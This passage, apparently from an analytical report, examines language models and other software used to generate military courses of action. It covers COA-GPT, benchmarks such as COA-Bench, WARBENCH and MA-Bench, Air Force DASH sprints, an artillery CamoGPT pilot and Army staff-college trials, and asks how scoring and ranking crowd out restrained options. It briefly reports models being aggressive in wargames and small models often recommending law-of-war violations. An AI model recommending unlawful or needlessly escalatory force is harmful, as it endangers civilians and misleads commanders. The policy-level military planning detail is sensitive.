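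Drawing on a map may well explain a plan better than typing coordinates, but it doesn't necessarily increase the range of options. A commander can draw a line where she wants her forces to stop, but the model can only use that line if it has a command for stopping. The laboratory's announcement doesn't describe the current list of commands or how the system now scores plans.

The announcement also includes no test results, and there appears to be no published evaluation of COA-GPT since the 2024 paper. Its program manager, Amar Marathe, says the system makes planners faster, more efficient and more effective. The 2024 results support the claim about speed but are weak evidence about effectiveness, since they come from one scenario and from models that are now far behind the best available. The laboratory calls COA-GPT a testbed and plans to study how generative AI changes the work of planning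 staffs and which skills planners will need most.

### The "body count" objection

The most detailed published criticism of COA-GPT's scoring comes from Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* compares the system's count of enemy casualties to McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam, where American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors and the figures could not measure the enemy's will to keep fighting. He warns that choosing the plan that kills the most enemies could mean passing over an encirclement or a penetration, either of which might win with less bloodshed. Such a plan could also cause harm that nobody measures and turn a tactical victory into a strategic defeat.

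The comparison is only partly fair. COA-GPT's score isn't a pure body count, since it also subtracts friendly losses and rewards movement, and its figures come from a simulator rather than from people who might have a reason to inflate them. Gallitelli limits the warning to planners who look at enemy casualties in isolation. But the table above supports his broader point by showing that a rule can include friendly losses and still rate an attack with heavy losses above a successful raid.

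His other main objection is that COA-GPT assumes a "closed ontology", meaning a world where the planner knows everything that exists and what it is worth. The prompt gave the model the exact position of every enemy unit, so it never had to plan around missing or false reports. The score also weighted all losses equally, so losing the only reconnaissance unit lowered it as much as losing one of nine armor units, and each friendly loss subtracted exactly as many points as an enemy loss added. Uncertainty matters for the list of options because it is one of the main reasons for a cautious plan. A commander who doesn't know what is across the river has good reason to send scouts first, while one who can see everything has less to gain by waiting.

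Gallitelli also worries about tactical overfitting, where a system produces plans that are perfect in a simulated world but fail in the real one. Overfitting in the technical sense is more of a risk for the reinforcement-learning programs, which trained on this battle thousands of times. One of COA-GPT's advantages is that GPT-4-Turbo had no such training. The scripted feedback is easier to criticize for overfitting, because both instructions suited the particular enemy units in TigerClaw.

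He is otherwise fairly optimistic about the system. He argues that a human staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT could generate dozens, with different routes, risks and priorities for artillery fire. He also argues that including doctrine in the prompt would make the quality of plans depend less on who is on the staff. Goecks and Waytowich tested only five plans per variant and did not measure how much the plans differed in kind. Because the plans are built from the same two commands, they might all be variations on an attack, even if there were dozens of them.

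### Moves and scores in later prototypes

Later projects have kept some of these limits and loosened others. The South Korean architecture that Park and colleagues proposed in April 2026 covers the whole planning process, but they ran no experiment with it. They leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics, which excludes diplomatic and political options before the software receives an order. They argue that current AI can generate every possible course of action if it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. In their example, a battalion's mission is to secure a hill and a road, so "every possible course of action" could only mean every way of doing that.

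Park and colleagues would test each plan in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely move, then compare plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. This is better than counting bridge crossings, and it lets a slow, safe plan compete with a fast, bloody one if both take the objective. Their architecture records hospitals and cultural sites when it maps the battlefield, but they don't list harm to these sites as a ranking criterion. They want the software to explain its rankings, and they leave the final decision to human commanders.

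*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) introduced COA-Bench in September 2026 to compare programs that generate plans. It allows a wider range of actions than COA-GPT. A plan is a chain of actions that can branch, so a planner can send reconnaissance ahead and then strike or withdraw depending on what it finds, which COA-GPT could not express. The 50 invented scenarios include combat and humanitarian evacuations, which have actions for medical care and public information.

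The scoring also leaves more room for caution. It combines a plan's effectiveness (*e*), cost (*c*) and risk (*r*):

quality = 0.5*e* − 0.3*c* − 0.2*r*

If a forceful plan rates 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.5 for both cost and risk, its quality is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.15. A cautious plan that is half as effective, at 0.4, but rates only 0.1 for both cost and risk also scores 0.15. However, the cautious plan will rarely reach 0.4 if effectiveness means only destroying the enemy.

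Vidra and colleagues also show that the simulated enemy affects how often a plan wins. When the opposing side made a single response to each plan, the planning side won 92 percent of the simulated battles. When the opponent could try eight responses and use the one with the highest quality score, the planning side's win rate fell to 82 percent. COA-GPT faced an enemy with one fixed routine, so its results may overstate how well its plans would do against an opponent who adapts.

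A software error in COA-Bench's first test made it appear that framing a scenario differently had no effect. The software stored the framing setting but generated the same plans regardless. The error is a useful example for anyone testing such a tool, because a less careful team might have reported the result as evidence of sound planning. After the error was fixed, framing did change the results. However, COA-Bench provides little evidence about language models so far, because the programs in the published tests picked plans by random sampling.

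Other researchers grade a plan's reasoning and legality as well as its results. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite COA-GPT when they warn that rewarding enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the mistakes of past wars of attrition. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and graded their decisions on target selection, use of resources, timing and preserving the force. They also measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the law of war, whereas COA-GPT's scoring would give an unlawful attack the same 10 points as a lawful one. The leading commercial models mostly complied, but the violation rate among small models designed to run on battlefield hardware approached 70 percent.

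*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests mission analysis rather than finished plans. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. Some requirements directly reward restraint. In one scenario, the United States sets up a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians, while its planners have orders to prepare for regime change but not to begin it. A model earns credit for pointing out the tension between the two and keeping them apart, and fails that requirement if it merges regime change into the protective operation. Other requirements subtract points for specific errors, such as treating an uncertain report as confirmed.

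The best of 20 models met 62 percent of the requirements. The researchers did not test human staffs, so it is unknown whether officers would do better or worse. About six in ten of the models' failures on positive requirements were omissions. The models passed 72 percent of the items on carrying forward limits already in the documents, but only 38 percent of those on identifying future decision points and the places to watch for them. For example, a model might repeat an order not to cross a border but omit that the commander will soon have to decide whether to stop.

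Safety filters can also remove options. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every analysis the model wrote for one of the ten crises and four out of five for another. The text stopped mid-sentence without explanation. Staff officers using such a tool would notice the unfinished text, but they would have no way to notice an option that the model had left out.

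Tests with commercial software and working units have found more basic problems. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted Palantir's AIP, a commercial AI platform, to write courses of action for a battalion. They trained a model further on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it misread data, handled map graphics poorly and gave inconsistent answers. With such a tool, the list of options could depend on which run the staff used.

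Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, went further in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. He said that language models are "not good for developing course of action" because they don't really understand three-dimensional space. COA-GPT's test would not have exposed that weakness, because its commands needed only two coordinates and the prompt supplied the location of every bridge.

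## Air Force and artillery trials that compared machine and human options

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force compared planning software with working military crews in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The crews were mostly air battle managers, who monitor the airspace on screens and assign aircraft to tasks. That May, an Army artillery brigade in Europe ran a smaller comparison using CamoGPT, an Army language model. The DASH experiments produced some of the most widely quoted figures about machine-made courses of action, including a claim that software plans 400 times faster than people.

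### Three decisions, taken in order

The Air Force built the sprints around its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which is a breakdown of decisions, not an AI system. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and each decision feeds into the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each sprint in 2025 focused on one of those 13.

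DASH-1, in April, covered a step called "perceive actionable entity", in which the software had to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, gives targeting, rescue and resupply as examples. DASH-2, in July, covered "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. DASH-3, in September, covered "generate battle courses of action", which adds the supporting aircraft, routes, timing and other help the main action needs.

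A restrained option is therefore most likely to appear in the first step, when the software can still propose something other than an attack. By the official definition, the question given to a DASH-2 tool already included "destroy". In practice, the tools' task may have been somewhat broader, because one DASH-2 participant talked about finding a sensor to investigate an object rather than a weapon to hit it.

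### Were the tools language models?

The public accounts don't settle this. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, said the organizers told companies what outputs were required and left the design entirely to them. The notice for a later sprint, the U.S. Air Force's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), invites many different AI and automation approaches.

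One company, the Virginia software firm Raft, announced that it had demonstrated two products at a DASH sprint, one of which combined data, AI agents and language models. The other, StarSage, made the decisions, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. Raft didn't name the sprint, but it used the term "BattleEffects", the Air Force's name for the output of DASH-1. The announcement shows that Raft's software included language models, but not that they wrote the options.

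The volume of output doesn't show what kind of tools were used either. A conventional program that combines aircraft and weapons from a table could easily produce thousands of matches an hour, and so could a language model running many requests at once. The DASH results are evidence about planning software in general and may or may not apply to language models.

### DASH-2: how much faster, and how many options?

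Six companies, which asked the Air Force not to name them, took part in DASH-2 alongside a team of military programmers. The developers watched crews work without software, then wrote their own tools and tested them in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers who would use them. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the generic scenario, one side's aircraft cross into enemy territory, bomb or shoot down their targets, and leave.

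When an order arrived, the tool produced a ranked list of available weapon systems, often with reasons for the ranking. The choices included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft.

Officials later gave figures that don't match. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, described the results to reporters at a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Ohlund gave his figures to DefenseScoop. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is the official account.

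| | Claude | Ohlund and the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Under ten seconds for software, or 16 times faster than people |
| Number of options | Ten from software, three from people | 30 times as many from software; two vendors each produced more than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour |
| Quality | The software's options were not all completely viable | The software's error rate was about the same as people's |

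Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold improvement, not a 16-fold one, and ten options are about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The officials may have been describing different vendors or runs. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager who took part, said the unaided process took about ten minutes, which would give a different ratio. Claude's figures do roughly fit the largest number in the table, since a tool producing ten options every eight seconds would produce 4,500 in an hour.

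The claim of "400 times faster" is Breaking Defense's own calculation. The reporter compared rates of production, dividing the number of plans by the time taken, which gives 1.25 plans a second for the software and one every 5.3 minutes for the people. A commander would have received the software's full list 120 times sooner than the human team's. Neither ratio includes the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the software's ten plans, the whole job would take a little over ten minutes, about 1.6 times faster than the human team's 16, assuming the human team's plans needed no further checking.

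Claude said that checking would remain necessary because the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. The headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word that usually refers to invented information, but here the tool would have left out a factor. That omission can make every infrared option on the list unsuitable, so having more of them gives a commander little protection. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

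His account of quality and the official one can both be true, because human crews make mistakes too. Software could produce many unworkable plans and still do no worse. Ohlund said about 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 percent. But at the same error rate, a longer list contains more bad plans. At 70 percent, a list of three would contain about one bad plan, a list of ten about three, and a list of 6,000 about 1,800.

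### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

DASH-3 again brought together six industry teams and one military team, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

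These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The official article gives no average for all seven teams' software and no score for the best human crew. Even if all seven tools were equally good, one would probably score highest by luck, and its score would overstate how good it was. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a fairer comparison would probably have shown a smaller gap.

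Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training by giving them problems that involved several services, under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To let civilian companies take part, the experiment used unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data that the crews knew from their jobs. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading beforehand, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to make decisions.

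The best tool's developers also helped it by cleaning up the data and translating the written guidance beforehand. Richards and Arrington treat this as one of two main qualifications to the result. The other is that a two-week sprint is very different from a real deployment. The Air Force hasn't said what the tool would have scored with the original documents.

Preparation of this kind can change the options as well as the score. Suppose the guidance is to protect a ship while avoiding any step that the other side could mistake for an attack. If a developer reduces this to a field labeled "protect ship", nothing in that field would lead the software to favor escorting the ship over bombing the launchers that threaten it. Nothing published suggests that this happened in Las Vegas. But the developers had to decide which parts of the guidance to keep, and a commander would need to see their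 version to know whether it included the part she cared about.

The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that anyone had fixed the problem with clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told SIGNAL Media that weather was an important part of the experiment, but Ohlund said in the official account that it wasn't a primary focus.

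The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can outperform people who are combining unfamiliar equipment in a hurry, as crews might well have to do in a real war. It is much weaker evidence about how the software would compare with experienced staff working with their own data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Tasks other than strikes

Several DASH-3 problems did not require an attack, such as moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, gathering intelligence on an unusual electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. DASH-1 had also allowed rescue, resupply and refueling. The tools could therefore write plans without a strike, at least when the problem required such a plan.

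That doesn't show whether they would offer restraint as an alternative to force, because moving aircraft to another base isn't an alternative to bombing someone. The drifting ship would be a better test. A staff could send an escort, arrange a tow, jam the sensors of anyone watching, warn other vessels away or attack first. A list with all five, rather than five ways of attacking first, would give the commander a real choice about escalation. The Air Force hasn't published the lists, so outsiders can't tell which kind the tools or the people produced.

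DASH-2 provides some evidence that software can add more cautious options to a list. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. Working with capabilities from other services made him consider a satellite, which would put no crew in danger. He thought the purpose of such tools was to suggest options that a person wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

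### What a viability score leaves out

The Air Force has not published the scoring rules for DASH-3. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and geographic routes. A plan that failed on one of these could presumably lose its "viable" rating.

As with the Army's "feasible" criterion, a plan can pass such a test and still be a mistake. A strike on a radar station across a border is viable if the bomber has fuel, escorts and a safe route, even if the strike would start a war. "Risk" might cover that danger, but it might equally mean only the risk of losing the bomber.

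The percentage of plans that are viable also doesn't show whether an option is missing. Suppose one tool writes ten versions of the same air strike, all of which would work. Another writes ten different kinds of plan, including a blockade, a warning and a withdrawal, and three of the ten have faults. The first tool scores 100 percent and the second 70 percent, although many commanders would rather have the second list and send back the three faulty plans. A developer could raise the score by dropping the unusual plans, because familiar ones are easier to get right.

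The organizers planned to measure more than viability. A solicitation for the course-of-action sprint, listed on BidNet Direct, includes measures of how many decision opportunities the team of people and software recognized or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the operator felt in the software's solution. Counting missed opportunities could reveal that a crew had overlooked a whole problem, but not necessarily that it had noticed the problem and considered only one kind of answer.

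Later sprints have posed messier problems. In the July 2026 scenario, the rules of engagement changed while the simulation was running, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said that crews had to weigh trade-offs when there was no perfect answer. Changing the rules is a useful test of restraint because a tool has to withdraw options that were lawful or permitted a few minutes earlier. The article reports no viability figures. When there is no perfect answer, evaluators would also have to judge which trade-offs were wise, which a pass mark for fuel and timing doesn't measure.

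### Three hundred options for each problem

Two DASH-2 vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A commander who sees three of those 300 sees 1 percent of the list, and one who sees ten sees about 3 percent. Reading them all is impractical. At ten seconds each, 300 options would take 50 minutes to read, and the full 6,000 that the software produced in one hour would take nearly 17 hours.

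A person or program therefore has to rank the options, and that ranking determines which ones the commander sees. The usual problem for a human staff is having too few options, since it may not have time to develop a fourth plan. With 300 drafts, the fourth plan may well exist but never reach the commander.

A list of 300 options can also be much less varied than its length suggests. Five aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three support packages make 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations, all of them strikes on the same target. In Henley's article, Ohlund illustrated the value of many options with a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. These options matter to the crew, whose lives may depend on the route, but they don't help a commander decide whether to bomb.

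Suppose instead that 30 of the 300 options are restrained, such as tracking the target or jamming its radar. Whether the commander sees any of them depends on how the software ranks the options. If options rank higher the more likely they are to destroy the target, all 30 could fall below every workable strike, and the commander would see none of them however many the software had generated. If options rank higher for keeping aircraft out of danger, the restrained ones could fill the top of the list. By comparison, random selection would put at least one restrained option on a list of three about 27 percent of the time, and on a list of ten about 66 percent of the time.

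Ohlund said that the DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. This partly addresses the worry, because the commander writes the intent and could use it to ask for caution. But somebody still has to convert a few sentences of intent into a formula or prompt that can rank 300 plans. The commander would need to know how that conversion works or see some lower-ranked options to tell whether it matched what she meant.

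Instead of showing the three highest-scoring plans, a developer could also have the software sort plans by type and show the best of each, such as one strike, one jamming plan and one plan to keep watching. The commander would not see the second-best and third-best strikes, which may differ from the best only in their route. According to the solicitation on BidNet Direct, the software would produce more courses of action than people could analyze by hand. The solicitation suggests displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several items. A good diagram might let a commander quickly see that every path ends in a strike.

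In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three decisions in a follow-on experiment called MASH. As Henley defines them in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommends actions, the second ranks capabilities for each action, and the third builds a full plan around the best-ranked match before moving to the next. An action that the first tool leaves out never gets a weapon, a route or a plan. A low-ranked match gets its plan later, possibly after the commander has already chosen.

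Ohlund said he wanted computers to go through every possible effect so the Air Force could give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". One captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared, but Ohlund expected such software to expand the number of viable options available to commanders. Commanders will see more of those options only if they have more time to look, or if the ranking puts more viable options in the few places on the screen.

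Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, has described the eventual system as a set of services that work "behind the glass", mostly out of the operator's sight, and offer options that counter human biases. The satellite example suggests that software could well do this. But a commander can't easily question a ranking she doesn't know about, whereas she can ask a staff officer why he left out a plan.

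### CamoGPT and the artillery brigade

CamoGPT is a language model that the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center developed and that soldiers can use on a classified network. In May 2025 the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, an American unit based in Germany, tested whether CamoGPT could plan artillery and rocket fire faster than a human staff. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* (Maxwell, Roger and Davis) describes the pilot. The brigade's commander and two other officers wrote the paper, so it is a unit's assessment of its own experiment.

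The test took place over a five-day training cycle during Swift Response 25, a military exercise. Planners gave CamoGPT a map of where they expected enemy forces to be, a list of high-payoff targets, map layers of their sensor coverage, ammunition forecasts and the ground forces' maneuver plans. They entered these as ordinary text prompts and structured documents. In under five minutes, the model produced several courses of action, each with targets in order of priority, a sequence for hitting them, the surveillance required and a resupply forecast.

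The model's drafts exposed problems that a hurried staff might have missed. Some targets lacked the surveillance needed to hit them, parts of the firing sequence did not make sense, and ammunition or other supplies would run critically low. Such findings can support restraint as well as speed, because a commander who learns that nobody is watching a target has a reason to wait before firing at it.

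CamoGPT was weaker at coordinating fire with the movement of ground forces, planning deception and judging context. It couldn't analyze terrain, had trouble with badly structured inputs and lacked the judgment to interpret the commander's intent. Misreading intent would be a serious weakness in a tool that also ranked its own drafts, because the Air Force wanted its software to rank options by that intent. Deception can also widen the range of options, since fooling an enemy into leaving a position can be an alternative to shelling it.

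Before CamoGPT wrote anything, the brigade limited the comparison to lethal surface-to-surface fires, meaning guns, rockets and missiles fired from the ground at targets on the ground. This excluded non-lethal options such as jamming a radio network or spreading false information. The inputs narrowed the options further. The list of high-payoff targets identified the targets worth hitting, and the maneuver plans already set out how the ground forces would fight. CamoGPT could choose the order of the targets and how to supply the guns, but a plan that left the targets alone would not have answered the request.

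This scope was reasonable for an artillery brigade, whose doctrinal role is to carry out strikes for a corps, a formation of several divisions, as Forte explains in *Integration of the Field Artillery Brigade*. But Maxwell and colleagues say that targeting staffs in a large war must produce both lethal and non-lethal effects, so the pilot tested only part of that job. The lack of jamming in the drafts therefore doesn't show whether CamoGPT itself tends to favor or avoid it.

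Unlike COA-GPT, which could give units only two commands, CamoGPT writes ordinary prose and could have described a jamming plan if the brigade had requested one and supplied information about its jammers. A request is easy to reword, but also easy to copy from a template without thinking. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* offers sample prompts for different staff sections. In the artillery sample, the model must allocate ammunition and identify high-value targets. In the protection sample, it must find weaknesses in a brigade's defenses and recommend ways to reduce threats. If two officers facing the same enemy used different samples, one could get an attack plan and the other a defensive plan.

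The brigade planned to add electronic warfare, information operations and space capabilities during Avenger Triad, a V Corps command-post exercise in October 2025. It also wanted connections to the Army's existing fire-control software and a graphical display for comparing courses of action. There seems to be no readily available public account of whether the brigade tested the non-lethal options or what the model did with them.

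Adding those capabilities would give the model more ways to affect a target, but even a non-lethal action, such as jamming a neighboring country's air defense radar, could escalate a crisis. If planners still began with a list of high-payoff targets, the model might suggest jamming a radar instead of shelling it, but it could not suggest leaving the radar alone unless they asked a different question.

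## Staffs that used models before and after writing the options

The artillery brigade asked CamoGPT for finished courses of action. Other military staffs have written the options themselves and used language models to analyze the mission beforehand and to test plans or write orders afterward. A model used this way can still influence the list of options, because the analysis defines the problem the staff must solve and the testing helps decide which plans are kept.

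### Marine officers and the early steps of planning

One of the first trials took place at Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, describe a model called Hermes, which volunteers from Scale AI adapted for an exercise about deterring an adversary without open fighting. Students mostly asked it for background on topics such as trade links, election dates, Chinese infrastructure investment and how a particular country used its diesel submarines. They then used the answers to refine their own COAs and to work out the adversary's.

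The students' exercise was about competition short of war, so many of these questions concerned non-military tools. A planner who has just read about a country's ports and elections may still be more likely to propose something other than a strike. Jensen and Tadross report no measurements, and Tadross worked for Scale AI, so the pilot is better evidence of what planners ask than of whether their plans improve.

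The Marine Corps Command and Staff College studied usage more systematically in the 2024–25 academic year. A few students had access to a language model in four of the year's five exercises. According to *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that these students were much more likely to use it early in planning, especially during mission analysis, than in later steps. Those who kept using it in the later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned to use it well.

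Students used the model mainly when working outside their own field, so the decline doesn't show that it was bad at writing options. An Army artillery officer, for example, was more eager to use it when his role in the exercise was supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their training, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant. Students in small groups also tended to settle questions by talking to each other.

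Chapa and Cantu think a model is most useful in mission analysis because they regard it as the stage where planners most clearly broaden their ideas. However, the same stage ends with a problem statement that narrows those ideas. An officer who asks a model what she has overlooked may end up with more options, but if she asks it to write the problem statement, she lets it help limit them. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) suggests having a model draft an initial problem statement before the staff's first formal planning session.

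### A machine-written problem statement

The Command and General Staff College (CGSC), the Army's school for mid-career officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tested how much of mission analysis a model could take over. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and Major Skyler Kepley, a student at the college, compares two teams working on the same scenario. One team of fourteen students analyzed the mission in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. The other team, of two students, built a set of AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform the Army already uses.

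The agents worked as a chain. One read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, then listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks. Another analyzed the enemy and the terrain. A "combined agent" merged their results and wrote the problem statement, the mission statement and the proposed criteria for judging COAs. The last agent turned everything into slides without access to the original documents.

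The pair finished in two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The 14 students took about five hours, although the published breakdown (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) adds up to 5.5. If everyone worked throughout, the pair used 4 person-hours and the students roughly 70. However, the pair's two hours include no rehearsal, and the article doesn't include how long anyone spent checking the agents' work.

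Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60 percent equivalent to the students', or 90 percent without the slides that relied on visuals. The agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions but couldn't draw them on a map. The ratings are the authors' own and measure resemblance rather than quality, since 100 percent meant an exact match with the human products. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students', though on a strict reading of the scale that improvement would have lowered the score.

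The agents' briefing also lacked risk assessments. Weist and Kepley attribute this to gaps in the agents' instructions, which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had generated. The omission could affect the list of options, because a staff that hasn't heard about a risk has little reason to write a plan that avoids it. The last agent received only what the others passed on, so it couldn't check the order for anything they had missed.

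Weist and Kepley acknowledge the criticism that a model's fluent prose can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would bring out by arguing. If half of a staff thinks the job is to destroy an enemy regiment and half thinks it is to keep the regiment out of a town, they may write an awkward sentence that contains both ideas. The commander can at least see from it that she has something to decide. Weist and Kepley respond that people should check the output and learn to write better instructions.

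### How mission analysis shapes plans that people write

Suppose a division orders a brigade to stop an enemy regiment from using a town as a supply base, while saving the brigade's strength for an offensive the following week. An agent condenses this to "How can the brigade defeat the regiment in the town before more supplies arrive?" The officers then write three plans themselves: attack from the west, attack from the south, or surround the town and attack at night. Nobody suggests cutting the supply road and leaving the regiment where it is, because that wouldn't defeat it. If the agent had kept the order's wording, cutting the road would have been an obvious option.

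An officer might add the road plan anyway, but the evaluation criteria could still count against it. The table gives invented scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Attack the town | Cut the road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 4 |
| Friendly strength preserved | 3 | 8 |
| Enemy losses | 8 | 2 |
| Civilian harm avoided | 3 | 8 |

If the agent proposes the first three criteria, the attack wins 20 points to 14. If it proposes civilian harm instead of enemy losses, the road plan wins 20 to 15. Changing one of the three criteria reverses the result, even though officers wrote both plans and scored them honestly.

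Proposing the criteria before anyone has a favorite plan is less of a safeguard when the same agent also writes the problem statement. An agent that has described the job as defeating a regiment will probably suggest enemy losses as a measure of success. Officers who know the criteria in advance may also not develop a plan that will score badly.

Human staffs can write narrow problem statements too, and a commander can change whatever she receives. Weist and Kepley don't reproduce either team's statement or criteria, so readers can't tell whether the agent's were narrower. Their test shows that a model can write these products quickly, in prose that officers may prefer to their own, which makes staffs more likely to adopt the model's versions.

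A model can also write the instructions that a staff starts from. In another CGSC training exercise, which Weist describes in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), a model played the corps headquarters for 61 students acting as a division staff. One medical officer with little experience of targeting ran the cell that used it. The model's summaries averaged 20 pages, compared with three at most in a typical earlier year, and they included updated commander's intent. A plan must fit the commander's intent to be suitable, so the model helped set one of the tests that a plan must pass. Weist warns that officers may accept such output uncritically and that models have tended to be aggressive in wargames.

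Assessments of the enemy can also influence the options, because a staff will write different defensive plans depending on which route it expects the enemy to take. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a CGSC group that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's Claude to judge which of five possible enemy plans was under way. After 40 updates, Claude estimated a 60 to 65 percent chance of an envelopment on one route and a 30 to 35 percent chance of a main attack on another. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the bridging equipment on the second route, and they kept Claude's view as a contrary opinion for discussion. The group's planned next version would also have an agent develop COAs.

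### Testing the options

CGSC students also used a model after writing their options. On November 12, 2025, 32 officers wargamed plans they had spent three days developing, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The plans were for a joint task force fighting a powerful enemy in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, the officers entered every unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet, and the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on the outcome, including losses, fuel levels and new intelligence.

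The officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams using manual methods completed no more than two and often only one. Nine is the total for two groups of 16, so if the groups played separately, each completed four or five, still at least twice as many as the fastest manual team. The officers who used the model also identified 40 percent more risks and branches (alternative versions of a plan for use if events change). The article doesn't include the underlying counts or how many of the extra risks mattered.

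Williams and his coauthors, who are instructors and students at the college, also claim that hundreds of random variations within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. This overstates the gain. Variations can show how much luck affects a result, but if the model underestimates how many missiles the enemy will fire, every variation will contain the same error.

The model underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so the officers raised the enemy's lethality to compensate. When the simulated enemy is too weak, a plan that sends ships within missile range looks safer than it is, and a plan that keeps them out of range seems to give up an opportunity for no benefit. Raising the enemy's lethality could therefore lead officers to reject the first plan and keep the second.

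In turn six, the model caught an error by the officers, flagging a coming fuel shortage at a staging base before the supply planners noticed it. A staff could respond to such a shortage by dropping the plan that depends on the base or by sending more fuel to keep the plan workable. At the end, the group compared its COAs using weighted scores, such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 for sustainability. Any uncaught mistake could have affected those scores.

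Officers checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a report of 800 to 1,200 words takes three to five minutes to read, so they must have either read it beforehand or checked only parts of it. According to the article, their corrections kept the game credible, and earlier versions, which lacked some of the safeguards, had favored friendly forces to an unacceptable degree.

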